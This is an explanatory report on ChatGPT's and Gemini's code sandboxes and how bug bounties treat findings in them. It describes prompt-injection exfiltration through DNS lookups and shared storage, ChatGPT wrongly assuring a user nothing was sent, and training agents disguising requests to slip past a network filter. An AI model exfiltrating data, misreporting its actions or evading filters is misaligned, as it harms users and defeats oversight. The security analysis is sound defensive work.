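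OpenAI opened a public GPT store two months after the launch, while the flaw was still there. The store made it normal to use GPTs built by strangers. Users had made more than 3 million GPTs by then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, but many were private and many had no use for Code Interpreter, so that total doesn't measure the risk. Rehberger doesn't report any attacks on real users.

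The fix explains why Stanley no longer found the overlap a month later. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* doesn't mention a test with a custom GPT, so his result is evidence that OpenAI's fix worked, but it doesn't cover custom GPTs, the case that had made the fix urgent.

Giving each conversation its own sandbox also doesn't separate two GPTs in the same conversation. ChatGPT let users call a second GPT into a chat by typing its name. In the OpenAI forum thread *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, a member did this, asked the second GPT to list file names, and concluded that files could pass between the two if both had Code Interpreter turned on. The user at least chose to bring the two together, but probably didn't think of it as giving one access to the other's files.

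### Did data ever pass between different users?

This flaw never put different users in the same container. Rehberger wrote that each user had an isolated one, which agrees with McMillan's explanation. Jurkovich also told a reader that no files had survived a reset so far. A malicious builder therefore had to wait for a victim to open the GPT.

A later report suggested that data might have passed between users, though nothing connects it with the sandbox. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's bug bounty program first closed the report as impossible to reproduce, then reopened it after an internal review found a real technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it and paid $2,000.

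Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to another user, but according to a later statement in the same document, OpenAI did not confirm that the data was another user's or even that it was personal information. Uzonyi suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in stored computations that OpenAI reuses to save time or a faulty search of uploaded documents. Neither involves running code in the sandbox, and OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

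Ivers had the same problem with his unfamiliar documents in 2023. Uzonyi recommends that companies compare such text with their own records before dismissing a report, because repeating the user's request can't show whether the first answer was real.

### A way out through name lookups

OpenAI had always blocked ordinary internet connections from ChatGPT's sandbox. In March 2026, the security company Check Point published evidence that data could still leave through domain name lookups.

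Computers connect to each other using numerical addresses, so a program must look up the address for example.com before it can connect. It sends a query to a nearby server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for names ending in example.com. Whoever owns that domain can run this server and see the queries it receives.

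The name a program looks up can itself contain information. If a program asks for the address of "anna.example.com", the owner of example.com learns the word "anna", even if no such computer exists. A series of lookups can carry a longer text in pieces, and the replies can carry information back. This method is called DNS tunnelling, after the Domain Name System that handles the lookups. Attackers have long used it to get data out of protected networks.

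Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that code in the sandbox couldn't open ordinary connections but could still make DNS lookups. The code sent queries to the resolver, which forwarded them outside as part of its normal work, so the code never contacted the attacker's computer directly.

To show what this could do to a user, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help. The GPT gave a medical assessment as intended, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

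The user then asked whether the data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't, and that the file was stored in a secure internal location. According to Check Point, the model didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer of data because it assumed the sandbox couldn't send anything out. No permission prompt appeared either. ChatGPT normally displays one before a GPT sends information to an outside service, showing what will be sent and where, but this safeguard didn't cover name lookups.

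The attack didn't require a custom GPT. In another demonstration, the user pasted a single malicious prompt into an ordinary conversation, and ChatGPT then sent out summaries of the messages that followed. People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and Check Point suggested that an attacker could disguise the malicious prompt as a trick for unlocking paid features. Check Point didn't say how often the attack worked.

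Because replies could travel back into the sandbox, the researchers could also send it commands and receive the results without anything appearing in the conversation. This would add little in a researcher's own sandbox, where Stanley could already run whatever he liked, but it would let an attacker search files uploaded to a victim's sandbox without persuading the model at each step. The commands still ran inside the sandbox, and the researchers didn't report reaching the host or anyone else's data from there.

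### How long was the route open?

Check Point reported the problem to OpenAI, which replied that it had already identified the underlying cause itself. The fix was fully in place on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Check Point doesn't say when it made its report or when OpenAI first noticed the problem, so OpenAI may have been about to fix it anyway, or may have known about it for months.

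Check Point's summary for customers, *When AI Trust Breaks*, calls the vulnerability "previously unknown", which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's reply. It also recommends Check Point's products for monitoring AI services, so the company has a commercial reason to make the danger sound large. But OpenAI acknowledged the problem and fixed it, so the main finding doesn't depend on trusting Check Point.

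The summary also says there is no indication that anyone used the flaw in a real attack, but it doesn't explain how Check Point could know this. Victims would have had little chance of noticing, and OpenAI was much better placed than Check Point to search its records for suspicious lookups.

Stanley had reported in June 2024 that name lookups didn't work. If he was right, the route opened at some point in the following 20 months, perhaps when OpenAI rebuilt the sandbox. But he may have missed something, since he mentions the failed lookups only in passing and doesn't describe his test.

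On 26 January 2026, 25 days before the fix was complete, Willison reported that web requests from the sandbox were blocked. That couldn't show whether the sandbox was leaking through name lookups, because a name lookup isn't a web request. For the same reason, OpenAI's help page could have been accurate in saying that code can't make web requests, even while the sandbox was leaking.

### Whose instructions and whose data?

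Stanley and most of the other early explorers gave the instructions themselves and ran the code in their own sandboxes. What they found belonged either to them or to OpenAI, which said it didn't mind. The two flaws involved a third party, a user who wanted to analyse a file or ask about a blood test and had no reason to think someone else was giving instructions.

| | Who gave the instructions | Whose data was exposed | What an attacker still needed |
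|---|---|---|---|
| Early file listings | The user | OpenAI's program files | No victim was involved |
| Shared storage | The builder of a custom GPT | The user's files from other conversations, and other builders' knowledge files | A way to get the data out, unless the aim was to alter files |
| Name lookups | The builder of a custom GPT or the author of a copied prompt | The user's messages and files in that conversation | A user who opened the GPT or pasted the prompt |

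Jurkovich and Rehberger both saw a file from one conversation appear in another, but what was harmless in Jurkovich's test had become a security flaw by Rehberger's. Between the two tests, OpenAI had introduced custom GPTs, which let strangers put instructions into a user's conversations, but it still gave each user a single sandbox. McMillan's assessment was about the older product. OpenAI needed to reconsider it when custom GPTs arrived, and Rehberger's report gave the company a reason to do so almost immediately.

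In mid-2023, McMillan placed the security boundary around the sandbox as a whole. OpenAI later told users that builders wouldn't see their chats, which in effect promised a second boundary, between a GPT's builder and the person using it. Both flaws threatened that second boundary without breaching the one around the sandbox. gVisor couldn't stop either one from being used, because the sandbox allowed both reading a file in its own folder and looking up a name.

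The two flaws would have been more dangerous together. Shared storage gave a stranger's GPT access to files from other conversations but no way to send them out, which name lookups could have provided. If Stanley's test was right, the flaws never existed at the same time, because OpenAI had separated the conversations in May 2024 and lookups still didn't work that June.

Custom GPTs are becoming a less important way to reach victims. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*, people with personal accounts can no longer create new ones, though existing GPTs still work. Attackers can still publish prompts for others to copy, or hide instructions in documents that someone else will upload.

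## Why did outsiders end up documenting these environments?

ChatGPT users who wanted to know which software the sandbox contained, or whether code running in it could reach the internet, often learned more from bloggers than from OpenAI. The most persistent blogger was Simon Willison, a programmer who began testing Code Interpreter in 2023. He mainly wanted to find out what he could do with it, so his posts are more like a manual than a security report.

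### Filling in for the manual

In April 2023 Willison wanted to use sqlite-utils, a Python package he had written, in the sandbox. Code there couldn't download packages, but he found he could upload one as a file and ChatGPT would install it for the rest of the conversation. He also had to upload the packages sqlite-utils depended on, except for three the sandbox already had.

In July 2024 he did the same with DuckDB, a database program. Its developers publish different files for different Python versions and types of computer, so he had ChatGPT identify its system before he chose one. He described this in a short entry that he later collected under *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*.

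A few days later Willison wrote about an easier method from another user, Nico Ritschel, who had built a custom GPT that called a small service on the open internet. The service fetched a package and split it into pieces small enough for ChatGPT to accept. ChatGPT then saved the pieces on a disk that the sandbox could read. Willison hadn't thought this was possible, because code in the sandbox had no internet connection of its own.

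In November 2024 Willison came across OpenAI's bug bounty rules while reading about someone else's investigation. He called the rules' few lines on Code Interpreter "significantly more useful than their official documentation". OpenAI described the inside of the sandbox in the rules because anyone who claims to have escaped has to know what it looks like. Most readers of the manual don't need that description, since they only want to use the tool for tasks such as making a chart.

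OpenAI also left changes out of its release notes. In March 2025 another user, Riley Goodside, noticed that Code Interpreter now worked with more of the company's models. Willison confirmed this by having one of them, o3-mini, run a short program, but found no mention of the change in the notes.

### What repeated visits show

On 10 June 2024 Willison created a public repository to track changes in Code Interpreter, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The repository holds copies of the sandbox's package list and OpenAI's internal code. It stores each version of a file and can show which lines differ between two dates, so a new package or an altered function is easy to spot.

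A single visit can't provide this. When Stanley read the 650 lines of OpenAI's internal web application that same month, he couldn't tell which lines were a year old and which OpenAI had added that week.

Repeated tests can also show that little has changed. The DuckDB file that worked in July 2024 was for Python 3.11. In March 2025, Willison's test with o3-mini printed version 3.11.8 with a build date of 12 March 2024, so OpenAI's copy of Python was almost a year old. This is consistent with his remark that Code Interpreter had received very few upgrades in its first two years.

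Changes came faster at the end of 2025. Willison reported one of them on 12 December in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* (2025). A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs, that a model can consult before a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form. Another user, eliasjudin, asked ChatGPT to compress its skills folder into a single file and published the contents. SourcePulse's *oai-skills* describes the result as a historical snapshot, which later users can compare with what they find.

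Someone has to keep checking the environments, though. *simonw repositories*, an undated list of Willison's projects, gives 12 April 2025 as the tracker's latest change. If he hasn't updated it since, it missed both the skills and the rebuilt environment that Leerink explored in December. Regularly testing name lookups would also have helped to date the leak that Check Point reported.

### The undocumented upgrade of January 2026

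Willison discovered the largest upgrade by accident. In January 2026 he asked ChatGPT how air quality in Los Angeles had changed over 20 years. In the notes it displayed while working, he saw a plan to fetch a spreadsheet with container.download, a tool that was new to him. He went on to test the tool, which fetches public files.

Willison found three other major changes, and couldn't find OpenAI's documentation for any of them:

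- ChatGPT could run shell commands directly. Before, it had to write a Python program that passed the command on.
- It could run programs in ten more languages, including JavaScript, Java and C. He checked each one with a program that printed a greeting.
- It could install packages for Python and JavaScript through OpenAI's internal servers, although the sandbox still blocked ordinary internet connections.

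The last two changes made much of his earlier advice unnecessary. In 2023 he had put effort into preparing copies of Lua and PHP that would run in the sandbox, and now PHP was already installed.

Willison tested package installation with cowsay, a joke package that draws a talking cow. ChatGPT's activity log showed the installer adding 41 packages in two seconds, and a short program then drew the cow. He trusted the log more than the reply because the model couldn't fabricate log entries. The new features also worked on a free account, so they weren't a preview for a few selected users.

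The sandbox's settings were a less reliable guide. They listed package servers for the programming language Rust and for Docker, but the sandbox had neither. Willison thought the entries might be a clue to future features. OpenAI may instead have copied one list of servers into several products, in which case the entries aren't evidence of its plans for ChatGPT.

### Ordinary chats and ChatGPT Work

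On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks such as preparing a report or building a website. The next day Willison (2026) quoted the company's attempt to explain where it ran. Work on the web and on phones ran in the cloud, while Work in the desktop app could also use files and programs on the user's computer. The same product name therefore covered two places where a program could run, and a mistake on the user's computer could damage an original file rather than a copy in OpenAI's container.

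Willison published *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026), his own account of the cloud version, on 30 August after what he called extensive experimentation. He found that ordinary chats still had no internet access and could apparently no longer install packages, while code in Work could go online. Users could limit Work to a list of approved sites, but there appeared to be no limit by default. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use Work.

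The two modes also stored files differently. Each ordinary chat started with a fresh set of files that no other chat could read. Work gave each session its own folder and kept it after the session ended, and later sessions could open it. Willison had 171 of these folders. If he changed a file in one session, the change appeared at once in other running sessions, though sessions couldn't connect to each other's programs.

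OpenAI treated shared storage and a hidden way out of the sandbox as flaws in ordinary ChatGPT and fixed both. Work has shared storage and an open connection by design. That may be reasonable for a tool meant to continue a project over several days, but it removes two obstacles that an attacker faced in an ordinary chat.

Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Work has all three, so hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to send a user's file to an attacker, though Willison didn't demonstrate such an attack. He expected OpenAI to rely on the automatic review it used in Codex, its programming tool, and wanted the company to explain its protections.

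Other outsiders were trying to work out how the product worked. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) offered an "external reconstruction" of its memory, browser and tools. The newsletter Latent Space published it despite having also interviewed someone at OpenAI about Work.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know when ordinary chats lost package installation. Willison's tests in January and August are too far apart to show whether OpenAI removed it before or after the Hugging Face incident. He had no announcement to go on when he found the feature or when he had to guess at its removal. His August results will also become outdated, because OpenAI had been changing Work rapidly since its launch.

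ChatGPT itself sometimes tried to do things the sandbox didn't allow. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a subscriber complained in July that it kept trying to fetch web pages from the sandbox and failing every time. The subscriber asked OpenAI to make ChatGPT report such failures and avoid conclusions that seemed to be based on pages it had never retrieved. This is one person's report, but it suggests that confusion about the sandbox could lead a reader to mistake an invented summary for a real one.

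### Should the companies publish more?

Willison asked OpenAI for official documentation in January, and said that an entry in the release notes would be a good start. By August he had a more specific complaint, that OpenAI explained what Work was for, such as writing a brief, but not what it could do. The company also left the model's instructions and tool descriptions out of the documentation. If it had published them, Willison wrote, he wouldn't have needed to write his article.

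He then got much of this information by asking for it. He had Work build a website listing all 223 of its tools, six of which he had added himself. The list didn't fully explain how Work controlled a web browser, so he also asked for copies of its skills. There were 44, including one that covered the browser.

OpenAI's secrecy therefore did little to stop curious users, but it left everyone else with a list compiled by a language model. A list from OpenAI would be easier to trust. The first version of the model's list had a gap that Willison noticed only because he already knew about the browser.

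Builders have more at stake than curious users. OpenAI's warning about knowledge files was limited, but builders who read it could at least turn Code Interpreter off. Users of Work have a similar interest in knowing that one session can open another session's files.

Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude also has a sandbox, has been more relaxed about its skills. In October 2025 Willison asked Claude for a copy of its skills folder and published the copy he received. He praised Anthropic for leaving the files visible, "presumably deliberately". In the Hacker News discussion of Carta's post, the Google engineer who worked on Gemini's sandbox replied that publishing a list of its packages was worth raising internally, but did not promise that Google would do so.

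One argument against publishing documentation is that the company must then keep it current. An outdated manual can mislead people more than a missing one, and users come to depend on whatever a company documents. OpenAI could drop package installation without explanation partly because it had never announced the feature. Upkeep is a weak objection to publishing package lists, because OpenAI builds its sandboxes from a prepared software image and could generate a new list automatically with each build. Explaining how storage, network access and outside tools work together would take more effort, and people would have to revise the explanation whenever one of them changed.

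Anyone with an account can have the sandbox print the version of each package, so leaving the versions out of the manual delays an attacker by perhaps a minute. This weakens the other argument against publishing details, which is that attackers can use them to look up known flaws in each version.

Secrecy makes more sense for defences outside the sandbox, such as monitoring and network filters, but even there it has limits. In September 2026 Willison wrote about OpenAI agents in training that had got past a network filter. The filter blocked most requests that could change data on a website, with exceptions for a few approved addresses. The agents learned of one exception from a setting inside their own sandbox and disguised forbidden requests as requests to that address. They did this without a published list of exceptions, though one would have saved them some work.

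Release notes can also help attackers find flaws. Willison cites the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's observation that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it using AI agents. If OpenAI withdrew package installation because of a flaw, an immediate explanation might have encouraged attackers to look for the same flaw elsewhere. That would justify delaying or omitting the explanation, but OpenAI could still have told users that the feature was gone.

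### Which older claims are out of date?

Many statements about ChatGPT's sandbox were accurate when someone made them and are wrong now. Some have even become true again.

| Claim from 2023 to 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The sandbox runs Ubuntu 20.04 (April 2023) | It ran Debian 12 by June 2024 |
| It has about 55 GB of memory and 16 processor cores (2023) | It had 1 GB and two processors in 2024, and about 4 GB and 56 apparently shared processors in 2026 |
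| Each process can run for 120 seconds (2023) | The limit was about 60 seconds in December 2025 |
| A user's conversations can share files (2023 to early 2024) | OpenAI separated ordinary chats in May 2024, but Work sessions share files by design |
| Programs run under the account "sandbox" (2024) | The main account was "oai" by December 2025, and some programs ran as root |
| Other programming languages have to be uploaded (2023) | Ten more were available in January 2026 |
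| Packages have to come from the user (2023) | ChatGPT could install them itself in January 2026, but apparently not by August |
| Code has no internet access (2023 to 2025) | This still held for ordinary chats in August 2026, but not for Work |

In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules listed the account name "sandbox" as a sign that code was still inside the sandbox. By the end of 2025, the account name was "oai", so a researcher could have mistaken an ordinary session for an escape unless OpenAI had updated the rules.

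The detailed accounts of Google's sandbox come from only two investigations, the later one in August 2024, so it is harder to say which findings are out of date. Neither investigation can show what Gemini's sandbox contains today.

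## Does a finding inside the sandbox count as a vulnerability?

Researchers who find something odd in a sandbox usually check the company's bug bounty rules to see whether it counts. But the rules only determine what the company will pay for, and a finding they exclude can still be a real problem. For example, OpenAI's first rules excluded attacks that used stolen passwords or tricked people into helping, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, though either can do serious damage.

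### What OpenAI pays for

The $20,000 that Figueroa hoped for was never a typical payment from OpenAI's bug bounty. When the programme opened in April 2023, it offered $200 to $6,500 per flaw and up to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries. Fortune (2023) reported that month that most rewards were between $200 and $300. By spring 2026 the maximum had risen to $100,000, but the average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

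OpenAI pays nothing for running code in the sandbox, according to the Code Interpreter rule that Willison quoted in November 2024. Researchers who think their code ran outside it must send OpenAI the line of output that identifies the system, and check for signs of the sandbox such as the 2016 kernel date and the account name.

This spares OpenAI many reports from people who mistake a container for one of its servers. However, the signs only help to identify an escape. Rehberger could have seen all of them while a custom GPT was reading files from another conversation, and OpenAI accepted that as a security problem.

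TechTarget reported that the programme also forbade researchers to disclose the flaws they submitted. According to BestHub's summary of the rules, *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, researchers had to keep the details confidential only until OpenAI authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days of the report.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the restriction was "shortsighted". She argued that problems OpenAI chose not to fix could still be dangerous, and that the public should hear about them. Her objection applies to in-sandbox findings, because OpenAI left most of them as they were.

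According to BestHub, researchers who came across OpenAI's confidential data also had to stop testing, report it and delete their copies. This rule was hard to apply in the sandbox. OpenAI said in its README that users could look at the files, but one folder had "internal" in its name, and users couldn't be sure whether anything in it was confidential.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff can move reports between this programme and the security bug bounty. The new programme accepts vulnerabilities that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. It also accepts attacks in which a stranger's text takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it leak the victim's data, if the attack works at least half the time.

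OpenAI's rewards for reporting abuse and safety risks are much smaller than those for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a maximum reward of $7,500, for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently and explain how to fix. OpenAI decides the amount.

### What Google pays for

In late 2025 Google was offering up to $101,010 for running code on its servers, a category that includes sandbox escapes. The reward was $75,000 for applications in its ordinary tier, and an exceptionally good report could earn 50% more. In November 2026 Google announced a higher reward for its cloud business, offering $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control, as reported by Arghire (2026) in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*.

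Two smaller entries in the 2025 rules are more relevant to findings inside the sandbox. Google doesn't treat visible version information as a bug, and someone who finds outdated software has to explain why it poses a definite risk. It does pay a standard $500 for what it calls incidents, which are security problems that aren't technical vulnerabilities. Google's example is an employee who accidentally makes a confidential document public.

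Google published separate criteria for AI products in October 2023, and several of them depend on what the researcher obtains. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions counts only if they contain sensitive information. Recovering training data counts only if the data is sensitive and not already public. Copying a model counts only if the model is confidential and the researcher gets its exact architecture or weights.

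In October 2025 Google turned this into a dedicated AI reward programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for attacks that leak sensitive data. One panel now considers each report under both the security and the abuse rewards, and pays the higher amount.

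### Where the rules run out

OpenAI's exclusion covers running code, but leaves open whether it's a vulnerability if that code finds something that shouldn't be there. For example, if an engineer left a working password in the internal folder, any user could print it with a permitted command, and OpenAI would surely want to know.

The Safety Bug Bounty partly fills this gap, but its rule on vulnerabilities that expose "proprietary" information is ambiguous. The 650-line application Stanley read was presumably OpenAI's property, though McMillan didn't consider such code private. Exposing it might qualify if "proprietary" means owned, but not if it means secret. The rule also requires a vulnerability, and the two sides disagree about whether there is one.

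Knowledge files fit even less well, because they belong to the builders of custom GPTs, not OpenAI. OpenAI directs reports about access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security programme. But it had warned builders that files could be downloaded, so it could reply that the access was authorised.

A better route may be OpenAI's promise to consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Willison's idea of a separate setting for each knowledge file would be such a remedy.

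Google's 2023 criteria have no entry for files found in a code sandbox either. Under its general rules, the proto files might have counted as a leak of internal data, worth up to $13,337, but that category is for flaws that leak or bypass significant security controls, and the sandbox let Carta and Gardner read the file. The $500 incident category fits better, although the cause was an automated build step rather than a careless employee.

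### If users are meant to control the sandbox

The first of three positions in this dispute is that nothing a user sees or does inside the sandbox is a flaw. McMillan and several of Jurkovich's readers argued along similar lines. On this view, a vulnerability lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent, but OpenAI meant users to run any Python program they liked, and any Python program can list folders, read files and start other programs. If OpenAI treated each of these abilities as a flaw, it would have to keep restricting a tool meant to run code, and its staff would have less time to strengthen the sandbox's isolation.

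Google applies the same principle to websites. It keeps certain domains for untrusted content, and running JavaScript there doesn't count as a bug unless the researcher shows that it affects sensitive user data. Google also doesn't count it as a bug when owners of blogs on its Blogger service add JavaScript to their own blogs.

Google's rules for its own websites are a clear exception to Figueroa's claim that, in any other software environment, what he had done would raise a red flag and earn a reward. Those rules exist for much the same reason as OpenAI's.

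The argument justifies letting users run code, but not everything the company has left where that code can reach it. Similarly, someone who rents a computer may expect full control of it, but would still report finding the previous customer's tax return on the disk.

The position also assumes that the person running the code is the person it could harm, which stopped being true once custom GPTs could include a stranger's instructions. It is therefore very strong for file listings but weak for the shared storage and the name lookups.

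### Can a harmless detail lead to an escape?

Figueroa worried about future attacks. An attacker who wants to break out of the sandbox needs to know how it is built, and any internal file may contain a clue. A company can't be sure that its sandbox has no flaws, so it shouldn't reveal how the sandbox is built. On this second view, exposure is a design flaw even if nobody can yet say how an attacker would use it.

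In 2014, Security Explorations broke through the Java layer of Google's App Engine. The company said its findings revealed a lot about Google's internal services and could be a good starting point for attacking the next layer, the operating system's sandbox. In its later study for Google, it listed several such findings as numbered issues, including a leaked file named passwd.borg and the ability to look up internal network names.

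Google paid US$50,000 for the earlier flaws, according to iTnews' *Google hands out largest-ever VRP bug bounty*, although it had locked the researchers out of their account before they could measure the full extent of the problem. The payment is weaker support than it looks for calling a finding inside ChatGPT's sandbox a vulnerability, because Security Explorations had broken a layer that was supposed to contain users, and OpenAI never promised that the Python interpreter would do that.

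The escape from Google's JavaScript sandbox that began with an error message is a better test. It involved Application Integration, a Google Cloud service where customers build automated workflows and can add their own JavaScript. PentesterLab's *Ruby, escapes and good memories* (31 August 2026) summarises the researcher's post, *Escaping Google Cloud Application Integration Sandbox*.

The service ran the JavaScript with Rhino, a program written in Java. The researcher first tried to reach Java directly and got a strange error from Rhino. The researcher then tried reflection, which lets a Java program find and call other code by name, and got a security error that contained the name of Google's permission checker.

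Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe what appears to be the same flaw and explain why the checker mattered. Rhino allowed reflection and also let a script alter the permission objects held in memory, and a user could combine the two to get past Java's security controls. MITRE's *CVE-2025-0982* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credits Tomas Lažauninkas with reporting it. The product, the engine and the use of reflection match PentesterLab's summary, but neither Google nor MITRE mentions the error message, so the match isn't certain.

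The case supports the second position in one respect. An error message is a very minor leak, but this one apparently saved the researcher a lot of searching, and nobody could have known that beforehand. A report containing only the message would probably have earned nothing, because under its general rules Google judges a flaw by its demonstrated impact and asks for a valid attack scenario.

But the error message didn't cause the escape. The permission objects would have been just as easy to alter if Google had hidden the checker's name, and a patient researcher might have found them anyway. A vaguer message would have been far less work than changing the engine, but it would have left the hole open. Google replaced Rhino with another engine, V8, for newly published workflows in January 2025, and blocked Rhino altogether on 30 March 2026.

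The kind of detail exposed also matters. The permission checker helped enforce the sandbox's boundary, and because Google had written it, outsiders couldn't simply download its code and study it. Most of what people found in ChatGPT's sandbox was ordinary public software inside the boundary. Knowing that the sandbox runs Debian 12 is little help in getting through gVisor, whose code anyone can read.

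Proto files support the second position more strongly, because they describe services outside the sandbox. In June 2026 Google fixed another flaw in Application Integration, which had let a customer send requests across Google's production network by using a task type reserved for internal use. Google doesn't say how the finder learned of that task type, but an outsider has to know or guess that a task type exists before trying to use it, and internal definitions can supply the names.

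A leak can also lead a researcher to keep looking. After reporting the Google service that gave out message definitions, brutecat was convinced there was more to find in it and began to examine every part that ran workflows. The service seemed to be connected with Application Integration.

AI may change how useful such clues are. PentesterLab also describes an experiment in which the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine. The model began with a published flaw in the kernel. As the testers repeatedly strengthened the environment, it progressed to combining several previously unknown flaws, after roughly 12 hours of exploring.

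An attacker like this can follow up clues that a person would find too tedious to pursue. It can also collect most of them without help, so hiding them delays an attack less than it used to. Hiding clues is therefore a poor substitute for strengthening the sandbox's isolation, but it takes little enough effort to be worth doing as well.

### When the file itself is confidential

A third position is that a finding counts as a vulnerability if it lets an outsider read a file that a company or customer meant to keep private, because the owner has lost something however good the isolation is. The proto files, for example, would have left Google even if gVisor were flawless.

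This was Carta's reason for reporting them, and the post advises bug hunters to learn what a company considers important.

Both companies have accepted part of this reasoning. Google pays for reports of confidential documents shared by mistake, even though these involve no break-in. OpenAI accepts reports about proprietary information even where its security rules wouldn't cover them. The amounts suggest they consider the harm limited, since Google's $500 for an incident is about 0.5% of its top reward for an escape.

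Only the owner knows what is meant to be secret, and researchers can't reliably tell from the contents. The string in Gemini's Python code that had looked like proof of secrecy was in a file Google had approved for exposure. The confidential part was a set of definitions that most people would have skipped.

A researcher can't tell from inside the sandbox whether a finding counts as a vulnerability, so it makes sense to ask the company. In its rules, Google tells researchers to report a possible problem as soon as they find it, and says its panel will consider the maximum impact even if the reporter missed it. This is a little more generous than another part of the same rules, which requires a demonstrated impact.

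A company could also abuse this position if its word alone makes a file confidential. It could call a file secret after an embarrassing leak, or call it harmless to avoid paying. OpenAI welcomed visitors in its README before the complaints, so it didn't invent the welcome afterwards as an excuse. Readers have less evidence for judging Google's treatment of the proto files. They have only Carta's account of Google's policy and Google's earlier reply to Security Explorations about a similar file.

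Knowledge files belong to the builder rather than to OpenAI, which owns the system. OpenAI's warning shifts some responsibility to the builder, but the files can still contain confidential material, such as a price list.

### Four questions about the main findings

Each position relies on a criterion that matters, and a finding can meet one and fail another. The table applies the same four questions to the main findings in ChatGPT's and Gemini's sandboxes. "Harmed" refers to people other than the one running the code.

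| Finding | Was a promised boundary crossed? | Was someone else harmed? | Was the material meant to be secret? | Did the vendor fix or reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File listings and internal application in ChatGPT | No | No | No, OpenAI expected users to look | No |
| Knowledge files of custom GPTs | Disputed: OpenAI warned builders but also blocked direct downloads | Builders could lose private material | Often, by the builder | OpenAI acknowledged a report but left the files readable by code |
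| Storage shared between a user's conversations | Yes, between a GPT's builder and its user | No known case, but a GPT could read or alter the user's files | Yes, by the user | Fixed in May 2024 |
| Data leaving ChatGPT through name lookups | Yes, data left without the user's approval | No known case outside demonstrations | Yes, by the user | Fixed in February 2026 |
| Python source code in Gemini | No | No | No, Google had approved its exposure | Nothing to fix |
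| Proto files in Gemini | No | No user data exposed; possible help to later attackers | Yes, by Google | Helped to win an event award; no payment reported |

OpenAI fixed only the two flaws that could have let a stranger reach a user's data. Neither involved a sandbox escape, so OpenAI used a different standard for repairs than the one in its bounty rules for Code Interpreter. It deserves credit for fixing them, but a researcher who read only the rules might have concluded that such flaws weren't worth reporting.

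Knowledge files are a harder case to explain, because Shen and colleagues showed that strangers could obtain other people's material on a large scale, and OpenAI still didn't close the route through Code Interpreter. The warning to builders probably explains much of the difference in OpenAI's response. OpenAI could tell builders that their files were downloadable and let them decide whether to upload them. It had never warned users that a holiday-planning GPT could read their bank files, and it could hardly have kept the feature if it had.

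On balance, the exposure of knowledge files looks like a design flaw that OpenAI disclosed. Disclosure alone is unlikely to stop builders from exposing files by mistake while they have to choose between running calculations and keeping their files private.

### Why the proto files counted and the file listings didn't

Both findings came from similar work. People ran permitted code, listed folders, found a program with an interesting name and copied it out. Nobody broke the isolation or reached another user's data. Extracting 579 MB in pieces took more effort than printing 650 lines, but the extra effort doesn't make that finding a vulnerability.

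What differed was the owner's intention. OpenAI expected users to see its files, while Google had never meant to release the proto files.

Carta and Gardner extracted Python source code and proto files from the same program, in the same week and by the same method. Google was unconcerned about the source code but recognised the exposure of the proto files as a vulnerability. The sandbox, its isolation and the researchers' skill were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different responses. The only difference was that Google had approved having the source code in the sandbox, but not the proto files.

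The setting also helped, because Google's engineers were at the event and could say which files were confidential. Figueroa had only a public list of rules. If he had found an equally confidential file in ChatGPT's sandbox, he would have had a good case for calling it a vulnerability, but he could not have learned that from the rule on Code Interpreter.
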